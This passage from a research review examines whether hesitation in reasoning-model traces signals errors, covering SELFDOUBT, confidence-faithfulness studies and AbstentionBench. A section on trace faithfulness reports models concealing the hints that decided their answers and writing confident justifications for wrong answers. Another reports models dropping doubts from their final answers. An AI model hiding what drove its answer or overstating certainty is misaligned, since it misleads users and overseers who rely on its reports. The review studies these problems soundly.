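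The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. GPT-4o labeled each trace yes or no, so a trace with one passing "I'm not sure" got the same label as a trace full of them. This discards a lot of information on MATH-500, where 55% of Qwen3-4B-Think's traces admitted uncertainty at least once. The averaging in the Qwen test also hides part of any effect, because a problem on which all eight traces are right contributes a difference of zero whatever the traces contain, and this model gets about 85% of MATH-500 right. Finally, the word counts include "wait" and "however", which don't necessarily express doubt. Neither paper tests these explanations against each other. The safest reading is that the presence of doubt in a small reasoning model's trace is a weak sign of whether the answer is wrong, though an unusual amount of hesitation may be a stronger one.

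Wang, Zhu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict correctness from the marker counts. It reached an F1 score of 0.75 for the larger model and 0.86 for the smaller one. F1 combines how often the classifier is right when it labels a response correct with the share of correct responses it identifies. These scores are hard to interpret, because if 76% of the responses in a test set are correct, a program that labels every response correct also gets 0.86. They don't mention keeping all responses to one question on the same side of the split between training and test data. If responses to the same question landed on both sides, the classifier could have learned which questions were hard.

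Nyandwi and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B-Think to express doubt at every step and to add caveats even when fairly confident. On MATH-500, the share of responses with admissions of uncertainty rose from 55.0% to 97.6%, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2%. On the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell from 58.4% to 46.3%. Besides changing the tone, the instruction interrupted the reasoning at every step. The experiment shows that telling a model to express doubt can lower its accuracy, but leaves open whether doubt expressed unprompted does too.

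### Corrections, and a judge that had the answers

By contrast, responses that contained a self-correction were right more often than the rest, by 12.4 percentage points in the text models and 20.1 in the image models. The difference remained across repeated attempts at the same problem, where Qwen3-4B-Think's traces with a self-correction were right 26.7 points more often than its other traces. Among responses in which the judge had found at least one reasoning failure, those with a self-correction were 39 points more likely to end in the right answer.

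A count of "wait" includes both self-corrections and expressions of confusion, so it can correlate positively or negatively with accuracy. The benefit of self-correction seems to shrink as models improve. In Qwen3-VL, it fell from 30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 at 32 billion, perhaps because the larger models had fewer mistakes to correct.

The study's judge, GPT-4o, used the label "confidence calibration" for certainty that fits the reasoning. Text models were right 99.6% of the time when it gave this label and 20.0% of the time when it didn't. But GPT-4o was given the correct answers when it assigned the labels, which could easily have led it to rate the reasoning behind wrong answers as weak and their wording as overconfident.

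Nyandwi and colleagues reply that the label does not simply track correctness, since the judge gave it to only 3.4% of the text models' lucky guesses, meaning right answers reached by flawed reasoning. That is a fair point, although the same judge also decided which answers were lucky guesses. It is more troubling that only 0.6% of the text models' wrong answers earned the label. A model that reasons poorly, says it is unsure and gets the answer wrong has expressed suitable confidence, so a good share of hesitant wrong answers should have earned it. Much of the +79.6 points therefore probably comes from the judge knowing the answer, and the label would be a poorer guide for anyone who has to judge a response without knowing it.

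The same problem could affect the self-correction result to a lesser degree, if the judge was more likely to call a change a correction when it led to the right answer. This is less of a concern for admissions of uncertainty, because the judge can recognize a phrase such as "I'm confused" whether or not the answer is right.

### SELFDOUBT: weighing hedges against checks

If expressed doubt correlates with error and checking correlates with success, a score that weighs doubt against checking should predict errors better than either alone. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) builds such a score from a single reasoning trace, without access to the model's internals.

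Pandey and colleagues start with two word lists, one for hedging and one for checking. They asked four language models, five times each, for 50 words that a speaker uses when uncertain and 50 that a speaker uses when testing an answer. They kept a word if at least three of the four models listed it in at least three of their five attempts. After removing outliers, they took the ten most typical words for each list. The hedging list includes "possibly", "maybe" and "presumably", and the checking list includes "check", "reassess" and "verifying".

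Each model has its own habits of speech, so the next step adapts the lists. The program takes 90 traces from the model, with no information about which are correct, and collects every phrase of one to three words that occurs in at least nine of them. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers, then compares each phrase g with the average of the checking words and the average of the hedging words:

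Δ(g) = similarity to checking − similarity to hedging

For gpt-oss-120b, the program adds a phrase to the checking list if its Δ is above 0.10, adds it to the hedging list if its Δ is below −0.15, and otherwise discards it. If "substitute back" had a similarity of 0.70 to checking and 0.45 to hedging, its Δ would be 0.25 and it would count as a check. Pandey and colleagues chose the cut-offs for each model by inspecting the results, so the procedure isn't fully automatic.

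With the lists in place, the program counts the hedges h and the checks v in a new trace and computes the hedge-to-verify ratio:

HVR = h / (v + 1)

The ratio is the number of hedges divided by the number of checks plus 1, where the 1 avoids division by zero. A trace with six hedges and two checks has a ratio of 2, and with five checks it would have a ratio of 1. The ratio is a rough way to distinguish resolved from unresolved doubt. It doesn't account for whether a check concerned the thing in doubt or whether the check succeeded, so a trace that repeats "let me check" without checking anything gets a lower ratio than it should.

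The final score combines this ratio with the model's stated confidence V:

score = z(−HVR) + z(V)

Here z is the number of standard deviations a value lies above or below that model's average, which puts the two quantities on the same scale. Suppose a model's average ratio is 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and its average stated confidence is 85% with a standard deviation of 10 points. A trace with a ratio of 2 shows more hesitation than average by two standard deviations, which contributes −2 to the score. A stated confidence of 95% is one standard deviation above average and contributes +1. The score is therefore −1, so the answer looks less reliable than this model's average despite the high stated confidence.

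Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of questions: 300 varied reasoning problems from BIG-Bench Hard, 198 science questions from GPQA-Diamond and 300 questions from MMLU-Pro. Four of the models gave full reasoning traces, but the providers of the other three release only a compressed summary. The table gives the AUROC of the full score, with the AUROC of the hedge-to-verify ratio alone in brackets.

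| Model | BIG-Bench Hard | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.83 (0.74) | 0.84 (0.81) | 0.85 (0.80) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 (0.70) | 0.74 (0.72) | 0.86 (0.81) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 (0.75) | 0.74 (0.71) | 0.83 (0.81) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.75 (0.73) | 0.81 (0.81) | 0.77 (0.80) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (summaries) | 0.81 (0.76) | 0.79 (0.69) | 0.91 (0.84) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (summaries) | 0.83 (0.77) | 0.83 (0.79) | 0.77 (0.72) |
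| Gemini 2.5 Flash (summaries) | 0.64 (0.65) | 0.66 (0.64) | 0.76 (0.71) |

The ratio beats guessing in all 21 combinations. Adding stated confidence usually helps, but Qwen3-4B's stated confidence predicts its accuracy poorly, and adding it lowers the score on MMLU-Pro. The method does worst on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose summaries yielded few usable phrases. On BIG-Bench Hard, using only the length of Gemini's summary gave a score of 0.83.

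Averaged over all 21 combinations, SELFDOUBT came out ahead of the methods it was compared with:

| Method | Responses needed | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SELFDOUBT | 1 | 0.790 |
| Trace length plus stated confidence | 1 | 0.775 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio alone | 1 | 0.751 |
| Stated confidence alone | 1 | 0.745 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.741 |
| Trace length alone | 1 | 0.696 |
| Semantic volume | 10 | 0.651 |
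| Geometric uncertainty | 10 | 0.636 |

Semantic entropy groups several sampled answers by meaning and measures how much they disagree. The other two methods that need ten responses measure how widely the responses vary in meaning. All three take roughly ten times as much computation as SELFDOUBT, which beat semantic entropy in 17 of the 21 combinations. SELFDOUBT beat trace length plus stated confidence in 12 combinations and lost in nine, a difference that chance could easily produce. It won nine of the 12 combinations with full traces but only three of the nine with summaries. Counting hedges and checks therefore seems to add something to measuring length when the full trace is available, but length may work as well for a user who receives only summaries.

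The most practical result is that 96.1% of traces with no hedges ended in an answer marked correct. These made up 1,384 of the 5,455 traces, but their share ranged from 53.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries to 4.3% of Qwen3-4B's traces and 0.9% of Gemini's summaries. One annotator reviewed the 54 answers marked wrong and judged only eight to be clear mistakes by the model. The others involved faulty answer keys, formatting mismatches or ambiguous questions. This review probably makes the method look a little better than it is, because the annotator did not check for wrong answers among the 1,330 marked correct.

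None of these results shows whether doubt reflects a hard question or a bad attempt. SELFDOUBT ranks one trace per question against traces for other questions. The invented example did the same, and doubt reached an AUROC of 0.64 there while carrying no information about individual attempts. Some of the 0.790 may reflect attempts that went wrong, but the experiment can't show how much. All the questions had fixed, short answers and most were multiple choice, so the method is untested on essays, code or advice. It also depends on wording, so a model trained to avoid "perhaps" would produce more traces without hedges while making just as many mistakes.

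### When a sign of difficulty is enough

Hedges are useful for deciding which questions deserve more effort, even if they show only which questions are hard. Pandey and colleagues simulated a system that accepts every answer that contains no hedges, accepts the others if their score is at least average, and passes the rest on, for example to a person. It accepted 70.7% of the answers, and 89.7% of those were right, compared with about 80.5% if it had accepted them all.

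A system can also use hesitation to decide when to switch to a stronger model. *TrigReason* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has a small model do most of the reasoning and a larger one take over for a few steps when words such as "wait" or "hmm" appear in several consecutive steps. The small models included DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and the larger ones QwQ-32B. Switching can help even if the small model hasn't made a mistake, as long as the larger model would handle the passage better. However, relying on hesitation alone would miss many errors. Zhao and colleagues found that small models' wrong steps often had unusually high token probabilities, so their system also switches to the larger model when it detects this. Its overall results therefore don't show how much the hesitation words contribute.

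Doubt in the trace may also help someone who reads a single answer. In the invented example, the model is right 70% of the time overall. A reader who can't tell easy questions from hard ones should lower that estimate to 58% on learning that the trace contained doubt, even though the doubt only reflects difficulty. An expert who can see that the question is hard already expects 50% and has no reason to change that estimate. Doubt that tracks difficulty is therefore more useful to readers who know less about the subject.

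If doubt reflects only the difficulty of a question, picking the least hesitant of several answers to it is no better than picking at random, because the difficulty is the same for all of them. The near-zero result for Qwen3-4B-Think suggests that whether a trace admits uncertainty would be a poor basis for choosing. The higher marker density that *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* found in wrong answers suggests that the amount of hesitation might help, at least for the two distilled R1 models. A simpler method is to take the most common answer, regardless of how hesitant any of them sounded. In the same study, this generally worked better for reasoning models than more elaborate ways of choosing or revising answers.

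## Does the wording of the reasoning match the model's internal confidence?

A model's wording can match its internal confidence even when the answer is wrong. For example, a model that has firmly learned a false date for a treaty might write "The treaty certainly dates from 1848". Another model may produce the right date every time but write "hmm, maybe 1846" out of habit, so its wording understates its confidence. Measures such as Behavioral Lift compare doubt with correctness, so they can't show whether the wording matches the model's internal confidence.

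If the wording of the reasoning matches the model's internal confidence, a trace gives readers information they could otherwise get only by inspecting the model's probabilities or sampling many answers. If it doesn't, much of the hesitation may be a writing style the model learned in training.

### Scoring the words and the confidence behind them

Gani and colleagues made this comparison for whole reasoning traces in June 2026. They split each trace into steps at the blank lines, scored each step with the formula given earlier, F = 1 − |D − C|, and averaged the scores. Suppose the three steps of a trace have decisiveness 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, and internal confidence 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8. The steps score 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0, so the trace scores 0.80. Comparing only the average decisiveness, 0.70, with the average confidence, 0.77, would give 0.93 and hide the middle step, where the wording was much less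 decisive than the model's internal confidence warranted.

Gemini-2.5-Flash rates the decisiveness of each step. Its ratings correlate well with human ratings on short hedged sentences (0.88) and less well on longer passages (0.63). In the examples given with its instructions, a pair of questions scores 0.011 and the phrase "not enough information" scores 1.0. A trace in which the model keeps asking itself questions will therefore score very low, while a flat statement that information is missing may count as fully decisive.

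Internal confidence is harder to measure, so Gani and colleagues estimate it in three ways. One of these, DeepConf, measures how strongly the model favours one next token over the others. At each position, it takes the five most likely tokens and averages the negative logarithms of their probabilities. If one token has 99.6% and the other four have 0.1% each, the average is 5.5. If all five have 20%, it is 1.6. Dividing by 8 and capping the result at 1 turns these values into 0.69 and 0.20. A model that is 99.6% sure of its next token therefore gets only 0.69, so the score is not a probability. Gani and colleagues chose 8 to fit the range they saw in early runs. Dividing by 10 instead would lower the 0.69 to 0.55 for the same token probabilities.

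Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC) starts from the probabilities of the tokens the model actually wrote. It uses the hidden states to select those with strong links to the previous step, averages them, and blends the result with the confidence so far:

new confidence = 0.4 × current step + 0.6 × confidence so far

If the confidence so far is 0.90 and the current step's confidence is 0.40, the new value is 0.70. RCC therefore falls gradually, even when the wording suddenly becomes doubtful.

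The sampling method described earlier generates ten continuations of the trace from the same point. Each is at most 200 tokens long, and a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, checks whether it agrees with the original step. To limit computation, Gani and colleagues test at most 20 steps per trace.

They tested seven open-weight models from 2024 and 2025: DeepSeek-R1, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from it (R1-8B below), QwQ-32B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and versions of the last two that were fine-tuned on reasoning traces. The questions came from five datasets: AIME (competition mathematics), SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions), Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (expert questions in many fields), LegalBench (legal reasoning) and MuSR (deduction from short stories).

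### A moderate match that says little about accuracy

The table shows two of the models on an easier and a harder dataset. Each match score is an average of F over traces, calculated so that every part of the model's confidence range counts equally.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Decisiveness | Match with RCC | Match with DeepConf | Match with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B, AIME | 62.8% | 0.834 | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.661 |
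| R1-8B, HLE | 6.3% | 0.680 | 0.760 | 0.785 | 0.651 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 86.9% | 0.753 | 0.777 | 0.766 | 0.665 |
| QwQ-32B, HLE | 11.2% | 0.545 | 0.710 | 0.742 | 0.660 |

R1-8B was right ten times as often on AIME as on HLE, yet its wording matched its internal confidence almost equally well on both. On HLE it was wrong 94% of the time, but its wording and its internal estimates both showed fairly high confidence. A reader who judged accuracy by the tone of these traces would be badly misled.

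Scores between 0.65 and 0.79 don't show that a model adjusts its wording to its internal confidence, because a model can score that high without doing so. If internal confidence ranges evenly from 0.5 to 0.9 and every step has a decisiveness of 0.7, the average gap is 0.1 and the score is 0.90, even though a reader couldn't tell from the wording which steps the model was less confident in.

Rank correlation is a better test because it shows whether decisiveness rises and falls with confidence. Across steps, the correlation with decisiveness was 0.45 for DeepConf, 0.21 for RCC and 0.16 for sampling (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one). Across whole traces, it was 0.63 for DeepConf and 0.10 for sampling. The wording therefore follows the token probabilities moderately well but hardly follows the stability of the reasoning. Gani and colleagues note that DeepConf tracks the local surface form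 of the text, so even its higher correlations may partly reflect the text itself.

Where words and confidence diverged, the words more often sounded too doubtful than too sure. Internal confidence exceeded decisiveness in 65% of examples by RCC and 54% by DeepConf, while the sampling estimates were above decisiveness almost as often as below it. This fits Scalena and colleagues' earlier finding that models keep hedging after their answer has settled. But which of the two is higher depends on how the estimates are scaled, and token probabilities can be high even in a doubtful sentence, because "sure" is easy to predict after "I'm not".

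### More doubtful words after training on reasoning traces

Gani and colleagues also compared each of two instruction-tuned models with a version of the same base model fine-tuned on reasoning traces. The traces came from SYNTHETIC-1, a collection of two million traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for mathematics and science problems. Each cell gives the value for the instruction-tuned model, then for the reasoning version.

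| Model and dataset | Decisiveness | RCC | DeepConf | Match with RCC | Match with DeepConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME | 0.793 → 0.634 | 0.882 → 0.881 | 0.775 → 0.842 | 0.819 → 0.694 | 0.781 → 0.664 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SuperGPQA | 0.804 → 0.463 | 0.841 → 0.888 | 0.739 → 0.787 | 0.821 → 0.529 | 0.797 → 0.602 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME | 0.974 → 0.750 | 0.943 → 0.927 | 0.964 → 0.874 | 0.914 → 0.783 | 0.900 → 0.767 |
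| Qwen2.5-7B, SuperGPQA | 0.959 → 0.584 | 0.911 → 0.925 | 0.909 → 0.822 | 0.884 → 0.642 | 0.854 → 0.682 |

On SuperGPQA, the Llama model's reasoning sounded much more doubtful, with decisiveness falling by 0.34, even though both internal estimates of its confidence rose by about 0.05. The Qwen result is less clear because DeepConf fell by 0.09 on SuperGPQA while decisiveness fell by 0.38. Some of that model's added caution may therefore reflect lower confidence, though the wording changed about four times as much as the estimate did.

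A weakness of this comparison is that the steps came from different kinds of text. Gani and colleagues took the reasoning models' steps from the marked block that contains their working, but the instruction-tuned models have no such block, so their steps came from their ordinary answers. Some of the drop in decisiveness may reflect the difference between working notes and a worked solution written for a reader.

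The mismatch between wording and internal confidence varies among models trained to reason. Qwen3-8B and R1-8B share a base model, but Qwen3-8B's developers trained it to reason, while R1-8B learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. On HLE, the match between wording and DeepConf was 0.546 for Qwen3-8B and 0.785 for R1-8B. Qwen3-8B had very high token-level confidence but hesitant wording, while R1-8B had lower internal confidence and more decisive wording. R1-8B also sounded more decisive than DeepSeek-R1, although DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate.

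### Later steps and better instructions

The match between the wording and the model's internal confidence improved towards the end of the trace in QwQ-32B but became slightly worse in R1-8B. A hedge in the last paragraph is therefore not necessarily a better sign of the model's confidence than one near the beginning, even though the model has done its checking by then. This makes it harder to judge whether a doubt remains when the trace ends.

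Telling the models to express their confidence faithfully did not help either. One prompt asked them to state their uncertainty in the trace, based only on their own perception. A stronger version also described the model as precisely aware of its internal uncertainty and listed 17 phrases with a number for each, such as "almost certain" (0.92) and "about even" (0.51). Similar prompts had improved the match between wording and internal confidence in models without reasoning training. In the reasoning models, the average change was close to zero under all three estimates of internal confidence.

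With the stronger prompt, R1-8B's accuracy on AIME rose from 62.8% to 77.2%, while its match scores moved by less than 0.01. In a MuSR story, the same model had to work out where a photographer would look for a lens that belonged in the safe. Without a special prompt, it was unsure whether "safe" meant a storage unit and chose the storage area. With the stronger prompt, it went back to the sentence about the lens, wrote that it was almost certain, and chose the safe. The prompt improved the reasoning in this case, but across the datasets it did not make the wording a better guide to internal confidence.

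### How uncertainty changes over a trace

Token probabilities can reveal trouble that the wording does not. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, ignored the words and followed uncertainty from token to token. They measured it in three ways:

- Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens.
- A second measure, p(1 − p), uses only the probability p of the chosen token and is highest when p is 0.5.
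- Epistemic uncertainty is meant to capture how well the training data support an output. The estimate depends on how much the output's probability would change if the model's parameters shifted slightly.

They applied each measure both to the next token and to the model's final answer, which produced six curves per trace. They summarised each curve by its average level in the early, middle and late parts, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. A simple classifier used these 30 numbers to predict whether the answer was right.

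On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 across five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Traces that led to correct answers generally had lower uncertainty throughout, and their uncertainty fell more steeply. The classifier reached an AUROC of up to 0.80 using only the first 300 tokens. However, 300 tokens may be most of a short worked solution but only a small part of a reasoning model's trace.

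The method was less dependable on ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles. Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.80, but Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 0.52, barely better than guessing, and the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B, scored 0.67 and 0.66. The classifier was also trained separately for each model and dataset, on traces already labelled right or wrong. That gives it an advantage over Self-Certainty, an average of token-level confidence that needs no labels. Self-Certainty was at chance for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, where the classifier reached 0.78, but it did as well as the classifier for Qwen3-0.6B.

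An uncertainty curve can help locate a doubtful step in a model's reasoning. On a question about rolling a die, Qwen3-0.6B correctly calculated the two probabilities, 50% and 25%, then had to decide whether "how much more likely" meant their ratio or their difference. It chose the ratio and answered 200%, but the expected answer was 25%. Uncertainty at that choice rose to about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding passage. However, a peak alone does not identify an error. The largest relative peaks came at the opening of the trace and at the "Final Answer" heading, and Grünefeld and colleagues attribute those peaks to the way the text divides into tokens.

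### How length distorts the estimates

Trace length can distort these estimates, just as it can distort counts of hedges. Braun, Loose and colleagues (*U-Space*, 2026) tested this by lengthening traces without adding relevant reasoning. They gave Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, 24 easy factual questions such as "What color is snow?" and recorded its answers with an empty reasoning block. They then filled the block with up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3, ...") and confirmed that the model's preferred answer stayed the same at every length.

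The counting was irrelevant to whether snow is white, but it changed most of the estimates. Scores that add up uncertainty over tokens kept rising because each number added a little more. Scores that average over tokens, including DeepConf, drifted towards the value for the counting. The same model with the same answer could therefore look more or less certain depending on how the score is calculated.

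This complicates the comparison of instruction-tuned and reasoning models, because the reasoning versions wrote roughly eight to eleven times as many tokens. If a long trace contains many predictable passages, such as restatements of the question, its average token confidence may stay high for that reason alone. Gani and colleagues plotted the match between wording and internal confidence against trace length and found no simple relationship, which makes length less likely to be the whole explanation. But they compared traces from R1-8B and QwQ-32B, not from the instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of Llama or Qwen2.5.

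Real traces are also less repetitive than counting. Braun and colleagues tested Gemma 4, Qwen3.5-27B and Magistral Small on four sets of 1,000 questions. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.69 across all responses and 0.52 among responses of similar length. DeepConf's AUROC fell only from 0.68 to 0.66, so most of what it detects in ordinary traces is something other than length.

Braun and colleagues also built their own estimate, U-Lens, which uses the hidden states to measure doubt. They took published lists of words that express doubt or certainty and found the directions in the hidden states that make the model more likely to produce those words. U-Lens measures how far the hidden state at the end of the trace points towards doubt and multiplies this by the average entropy of the trace. Among responses of similar length, it scored 0.69, the best of the methods tested.

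Counting the doubt words in the text did much worse, at 0.52 to 0.59 depending on the model. U-Lens predicted errors as well as it did overall in the 77% of Gemma 4's traces that contained none of these words, so the model's internal state can indicate a likely error even when none of them appear. However, the list includes words such as "ambiguous", "inconclusive" and "dubious", so a trace without any of them may still contain many uses of "wait" and "hmm".

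The internal state can also affect the wording. When Braun and colleagues pushed the hidden states towards doubt, the models began to hesitate even on simple questions. However, the correlations from Gani and colleagues suggest that the link between the two is weak in ordinary use.

### When the trace leaves out the reason for an answer

A trace can also mislead by omitting what determined the answer. In 2025, Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. When a model changed its answer to the hinted option, the researchers checked whether its trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. The traces that omitted the hint were longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

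In a related experiment, the researchers rewarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. It learned to do so in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Often the trace instead contained an argument for the wrong answer, with no visible doubt and no sign that the answer came from the hint.

Anthropic lists as a limitation that the models could answer the questions without much reasoning. The deciding factor may be harder to leave out of the trace on problems that the model needs the trace to solve. A 2026 replication on thirty models, including newer Claude, GPT and Gemini versions, found that all of them still followed some wrong hints, but it could not reproduce the figures for DeepSeek-R1. The 39% that Anthropic reported for R1 depends heavily on which model judges whether a trace acknowledges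 the hint. With a recent judge model, the measured rate was far higher, while an older judge gave a rate close to the original.

### Is there one internal confidence to match?

Comparing a model's words with its internal confidence assumes that it has an internal confidence. Gani and colleagues question this because their three estimates of confidence often disagree about the same text. In one LegalBench example, QwQ-32B had to decide whether a sentence about powers of attorney overruled an earlier court decision. Its trace included "But I'm uncertain because the absence of prior case details makes it speculative" and had an average decisiveness of 0.565. DeepConf put the model's confidence at 0.68, RCC at 0.73 and sampling at 0.88. The wording therefore scored 0.87 for faithfulness by one estimate and 0.62 by another.

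Other results suggest that models have more than one kind of confidence. Grünefeld and colleagues found that most measures of uncertainty were higher in traces that ended in wrong answers, but epistemic uncertainty about the answer itself was lower. They interpret this as a model taking poorly supported steps towards a wrong answer that resembles its training data. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, entropy predicted errors better than the doubt directions in Qwen3.5 but worse in Magistral. Combining the two predicted errors better than either alone in all three models, so each contains information that the other lacks.

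The disagreement is less puzzling if the estimates measure different kinds of confidence. Suppose a model writes, "I'll try substitution, though I'm not sure it will work." The next word may be easy to predict, while only four of ten continuations may use substitution and nine of ten may still reach the same final answer. The model would then have high confidence in the next word and the answer, but low confidence in the method. The hedge is about the method, so it should match that low confidence. A score based on next-word probabilities would count the sentence as unfaithful even though its wording was appropriate.

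The sampling estimate has a similar limitation, because it measures how reliably a model would repeat its steps, and a short mistake can be easier to repeat than a long, correct deduction. On a MuSR question about where a pilot would look for a logbook, QwQ-32B wrote three steps and gave the wrong answer with a sampling confidence of 1.0. R1-8B answered correctly after 147 steps, but its sampling confidence was only 0.54.

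The objection weakens some of the findings more than others. R1-8B's wording is more faithful than QwQ-32B's according to RCC and DeepConf, but slightly less faithful according to sampling, so the ranking depends on the estimate. The finding that the match is weaker after training on reasoning traces is better supported, since it appears in both models, on both datasets and under both estimates that Gani and colleagues reported for them. The prompts failed under all three estimates. But all three measure the model's confidence in individual steps, and someone relying on the final answer needs to know how confident the model is in that answer.

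## How much of the doubt reaches the final answer?

Most people who ask a model a question read only the final answer, so doubt in the trace helps them only if the answer repeats it. The answer doesn't need to repeat every doubt, though. In the leap-year example, a caveat made sense only in the run that never checked whether 2028 is a leap year.

Developers' written rules are consistent with this. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, the models should be calibrated and open about their confidence. Their reasoning can be exploratory, as long as it is continuous with the final response. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, calls for a model to express uncertainty when a question goes beyond what it knows. The first version, from May 2024, also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident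 right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. That ranking favors hedging only when the answer is wrong, so a model that copied every "wait" from its reasoning into its answers would do badly too.

To measure how much justified doubt reaches the final answer, researchers need questions on which they know doubt is justified, such as those with no definite answer. Careful reasoning can't settle these questions, so the doubt should remain at the end of the trace and appear in the answer.

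### Questions without a definite answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some questions have no known answer, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics. Others rest on a false premise, depend on recent events or personal opinion, or leave unclear what the user wants. Many lack a necessary detail. For example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The datasets also contain answerable questions, to catch models that abstain too often.

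A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response abstained. A caveat or a partial answer that pointed out the problem counted as abstaining, so a response that did not count gave the reader almost no sign of doubt. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, was close to 100% for most models on most datasets.

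The test included two reasoning models along with the instruction-tuned models they came from. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B comes from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1-32B comes from Qwen2.5 32B. The table gives averages over the datasets, scored on the final answer alone.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 81% | 46% |
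| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1-32B | 80% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |

Both reasoning models were more accurate than their originals and much less likely to abstain. Abstention recall fell by 20 percentage points in one pair and 28 in the other. Kirichenko and colleagues report the average fall as 24%, meaning percentage points. Relative to the originals' recall, the falls were 30% and 39%. Recall also fell on mathematics and science questions, which reasoning training concentrates on.

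OpenAI's o1 did not share this weakness. It abstained as often as Llama 3.3 and nearly as often as GPT-4o, so a reasoning model can be accurate and still abstain about as often as other models. The version of o1 from before its reasoning training is not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can measure what that training changed.

In one of the failures that Kirichenko and colleagues print, s1.1 expresses doubt in its trace but not in its final answer. The problem is to find how fast the top of a ladder is sliding when it is 3 metres above the ground, but the ladder's length and the speed of its foot are missing. In its trace, s1.1 writes that the length is missing and that the user may have forgotten it. It then tries lengths of 5 metres, 6 metres and 3√2 metres, works backwards from the multiple-choice options, and writes that "this is going in circles". Its final answer is 6√2, option B, with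 no caveat.

In another example, the whole question is "Where did they meet, and where is the chain heading?", followed by four pairs of places in a cell. The model again writes in its trace that the question is unclear, but then picks "ribosome to the proteasome" and adds a confident paragraph about how cells tag damaged proteins for destruction. Nothing in the answer indicates that the model never worked out who "they" were.

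### How the test may have encouraged definite answers

The procedure may explain some of these failures. Each reasoning model had 4,000 tokens for its trace, after which the software forced it to answer. For s1.1, the software also inserted "Final Answer:" at the start of the reply, as the model's developers do in their own tests. A reply that continues from those words is less likely to be a request for the length of a ladder. Both printed traces stop mid-argument, which suggests that the token limit cut them off before the reasoning reached a decision about the missing information.

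The token limit can't be the whole explanation. On school-level word problems, the distilled R1 model usually finished its trace well within the limit, often in fewer than 512 tokens, and it still abstained much less often than Llama 3.3. The inserted words are harder to rule out as an explanation for s1.1. A fairer comparison would have let both versions of each model begin their answers freely.

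The judge is another source of error. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time, which is reasonable for a task with so many borderline cases. But like the judge in the study by Nyandwi and colleagues, it was given the correct labels, though with a warning that they might be unreliable. This could have inflated every model's score, so the gaps between models are more trustworthy than the individual scores.

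### Longer reasoning and later training

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether more reasoning helps a model recognise impossible questions by stopping s1.1's reasoning after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. Accuracy on answerable questions rose with the token budget, but recall of impossible questions did not improve on school-level problems with the context removed, and it fell on a separate set of unanswerable word problems. The distilled R1 model showed a similar pattern on the science questions and the harder mathematics questions.

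The pattern did not clearly hold for o1, whose users can choose low, medium or high reasoning effort. On the science questions, its recall was 63%, 78% and 60% at the three levels. On the two mathematics sets, recall barely changed, from 96% to 95% on one and from 71% to 68% on the other. More reasoning lowered abstention in some models and on some questions, but not consistently.

Tülu 3 is a family of open models with a public checkpoint from the end of each training stage, which makes it easier to see which stage matters. The models learned first from example responses, then from preferences between pairs of responses, and finally by reinforcement learning on mathematics and instruction-following tasks with checkable results.

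| Checkpoint | Recall, 8B model | Recall, 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base model | 44% | 49% |
| After example responses | 43% | 57% |
| After preference training | 53% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning | 51% | 66% |

Reinforcement learning lowered recall by two points in the smaller Tülu model and one point in the larger. Kirichenko and colleagues call this a surprising degradation and suspect that the clear-cut reward caused it, but the drop is small compared with the 20 and 28 points lost in the reasoning models. Those two models learned to reason by imitating traces from other models, not through reinforcement learning of their own. The Tülu result is therefore weak support for the idea that rewarding correct answers suppresses abstention. The gains before reinforcement learning are also hard to interpret, because Tülu's training data included examples from one of the benchmark's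 sources.

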